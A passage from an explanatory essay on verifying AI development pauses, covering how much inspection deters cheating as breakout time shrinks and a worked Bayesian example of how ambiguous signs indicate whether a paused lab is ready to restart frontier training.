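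*Agreements Have a Clock* also calculates how much inspection would deter cheating. At the start, inspections that would take an average of 31 months to find a violation are enough. They would catch only 32% of violations in time, but a cheater would lose so much if caught that cheating isn't worth the risk. By the end of the second year, the time needed to catch up has roughly halved, so the same inspections would catch only about 17% in time. Inspectors would then have to work about twice as intensively to deter cheating.

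With the paper's baseline figures, this becomes too expensive for the countries to accept after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. These durations depend on assumed values for winning the race and avoiding a catastrophe, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a payer should reassess breakout time throughout a pause and pay for more inspection as that time shrinks.

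Scher and colleagues accept a short breakout time so that people can keep using AI. They estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their agreement instead keeps the chips running under supervision and relies on strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

### Why signs of readiness are ambiguous

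A payer looking for signs that a company is ready to resume frontier training will find that almost all of them have an innocent explanation. Companies use much the same chips, models and staff to serve customers and do safety research as they do for frontier training, so a company with no intention of restarting might keep them all.

Suppose half of all paused programmes are ready to restart quickly, and an inspector looks for a sign that appears in 80% of ready programmes and 30% of unready ones, such as the old pretraining team still working in one department. Finding that sign would raise the probability that a programme is ready from 50% to about 73%. The starting percentages are invented, since nobody has enough experience of paused AI companies to measure them.

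Out of 100 programmes, 50 are ready and 50 are not. The inspector would see the sign in 40 of the ready ones and 15 of the unready ones. A programme that shows the sign therefore has a 40 in 55 (73%) chance of being ready.

If the inspector also finds a second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first, the chance of readiness rises to 88%, because she would see both signs in 32 of the ready programmes and, on average, 4.5 of the unready ones. If she looked for the first sign and didn't find it, the chance would fall to 22%.

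The 88% figure is right only if the signs are independent, and in practice they often won't be. Safety experiments might be the reason the company both kept its pretraining team together and still tests its training code every week. An inspector who counted these as separate signs would be too confident. If the second sign always appeared with the first, the chance would still be 73% after seeing both.

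Some obvious signs provide almost no evidence of readiness. If 95% of ready programmes and 90% of unready ones have kept their chips, finding the chips raises the chance of readiness from 50% to only 51%. Chips are still essential for a restart, so a payer should count them when estimating how large a model the company could train, but they are weak evidence of how soon it could start.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only 10% of paused programmes were ready, the first sign would raise the chance that a given programme was ready to just 23%. A government that assumed the worst and one that trusted the company could reach very different conclusions about the same department. Outsiders disagreed in a similar way about whether Anthropic's delay in 2026 had really slowed it down.

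The payer can choose contract terms that make the signs more informative. For example, the contract could require the company to move its pretraining staff into other teams and to get permission before running its full training code. A company that complied would look less ready, and one that kept the old team together would find it harder to explain why. In the earlier example, if the sign then appeared in only 5% of unready programmes but still in 80% of ready ones, seeing it once would raise the chance of readiness to 94%. These terms would probably also slow a restart, so they would suit a payer who wanted that much better than one who wanted the company to be able to respond to a rival.
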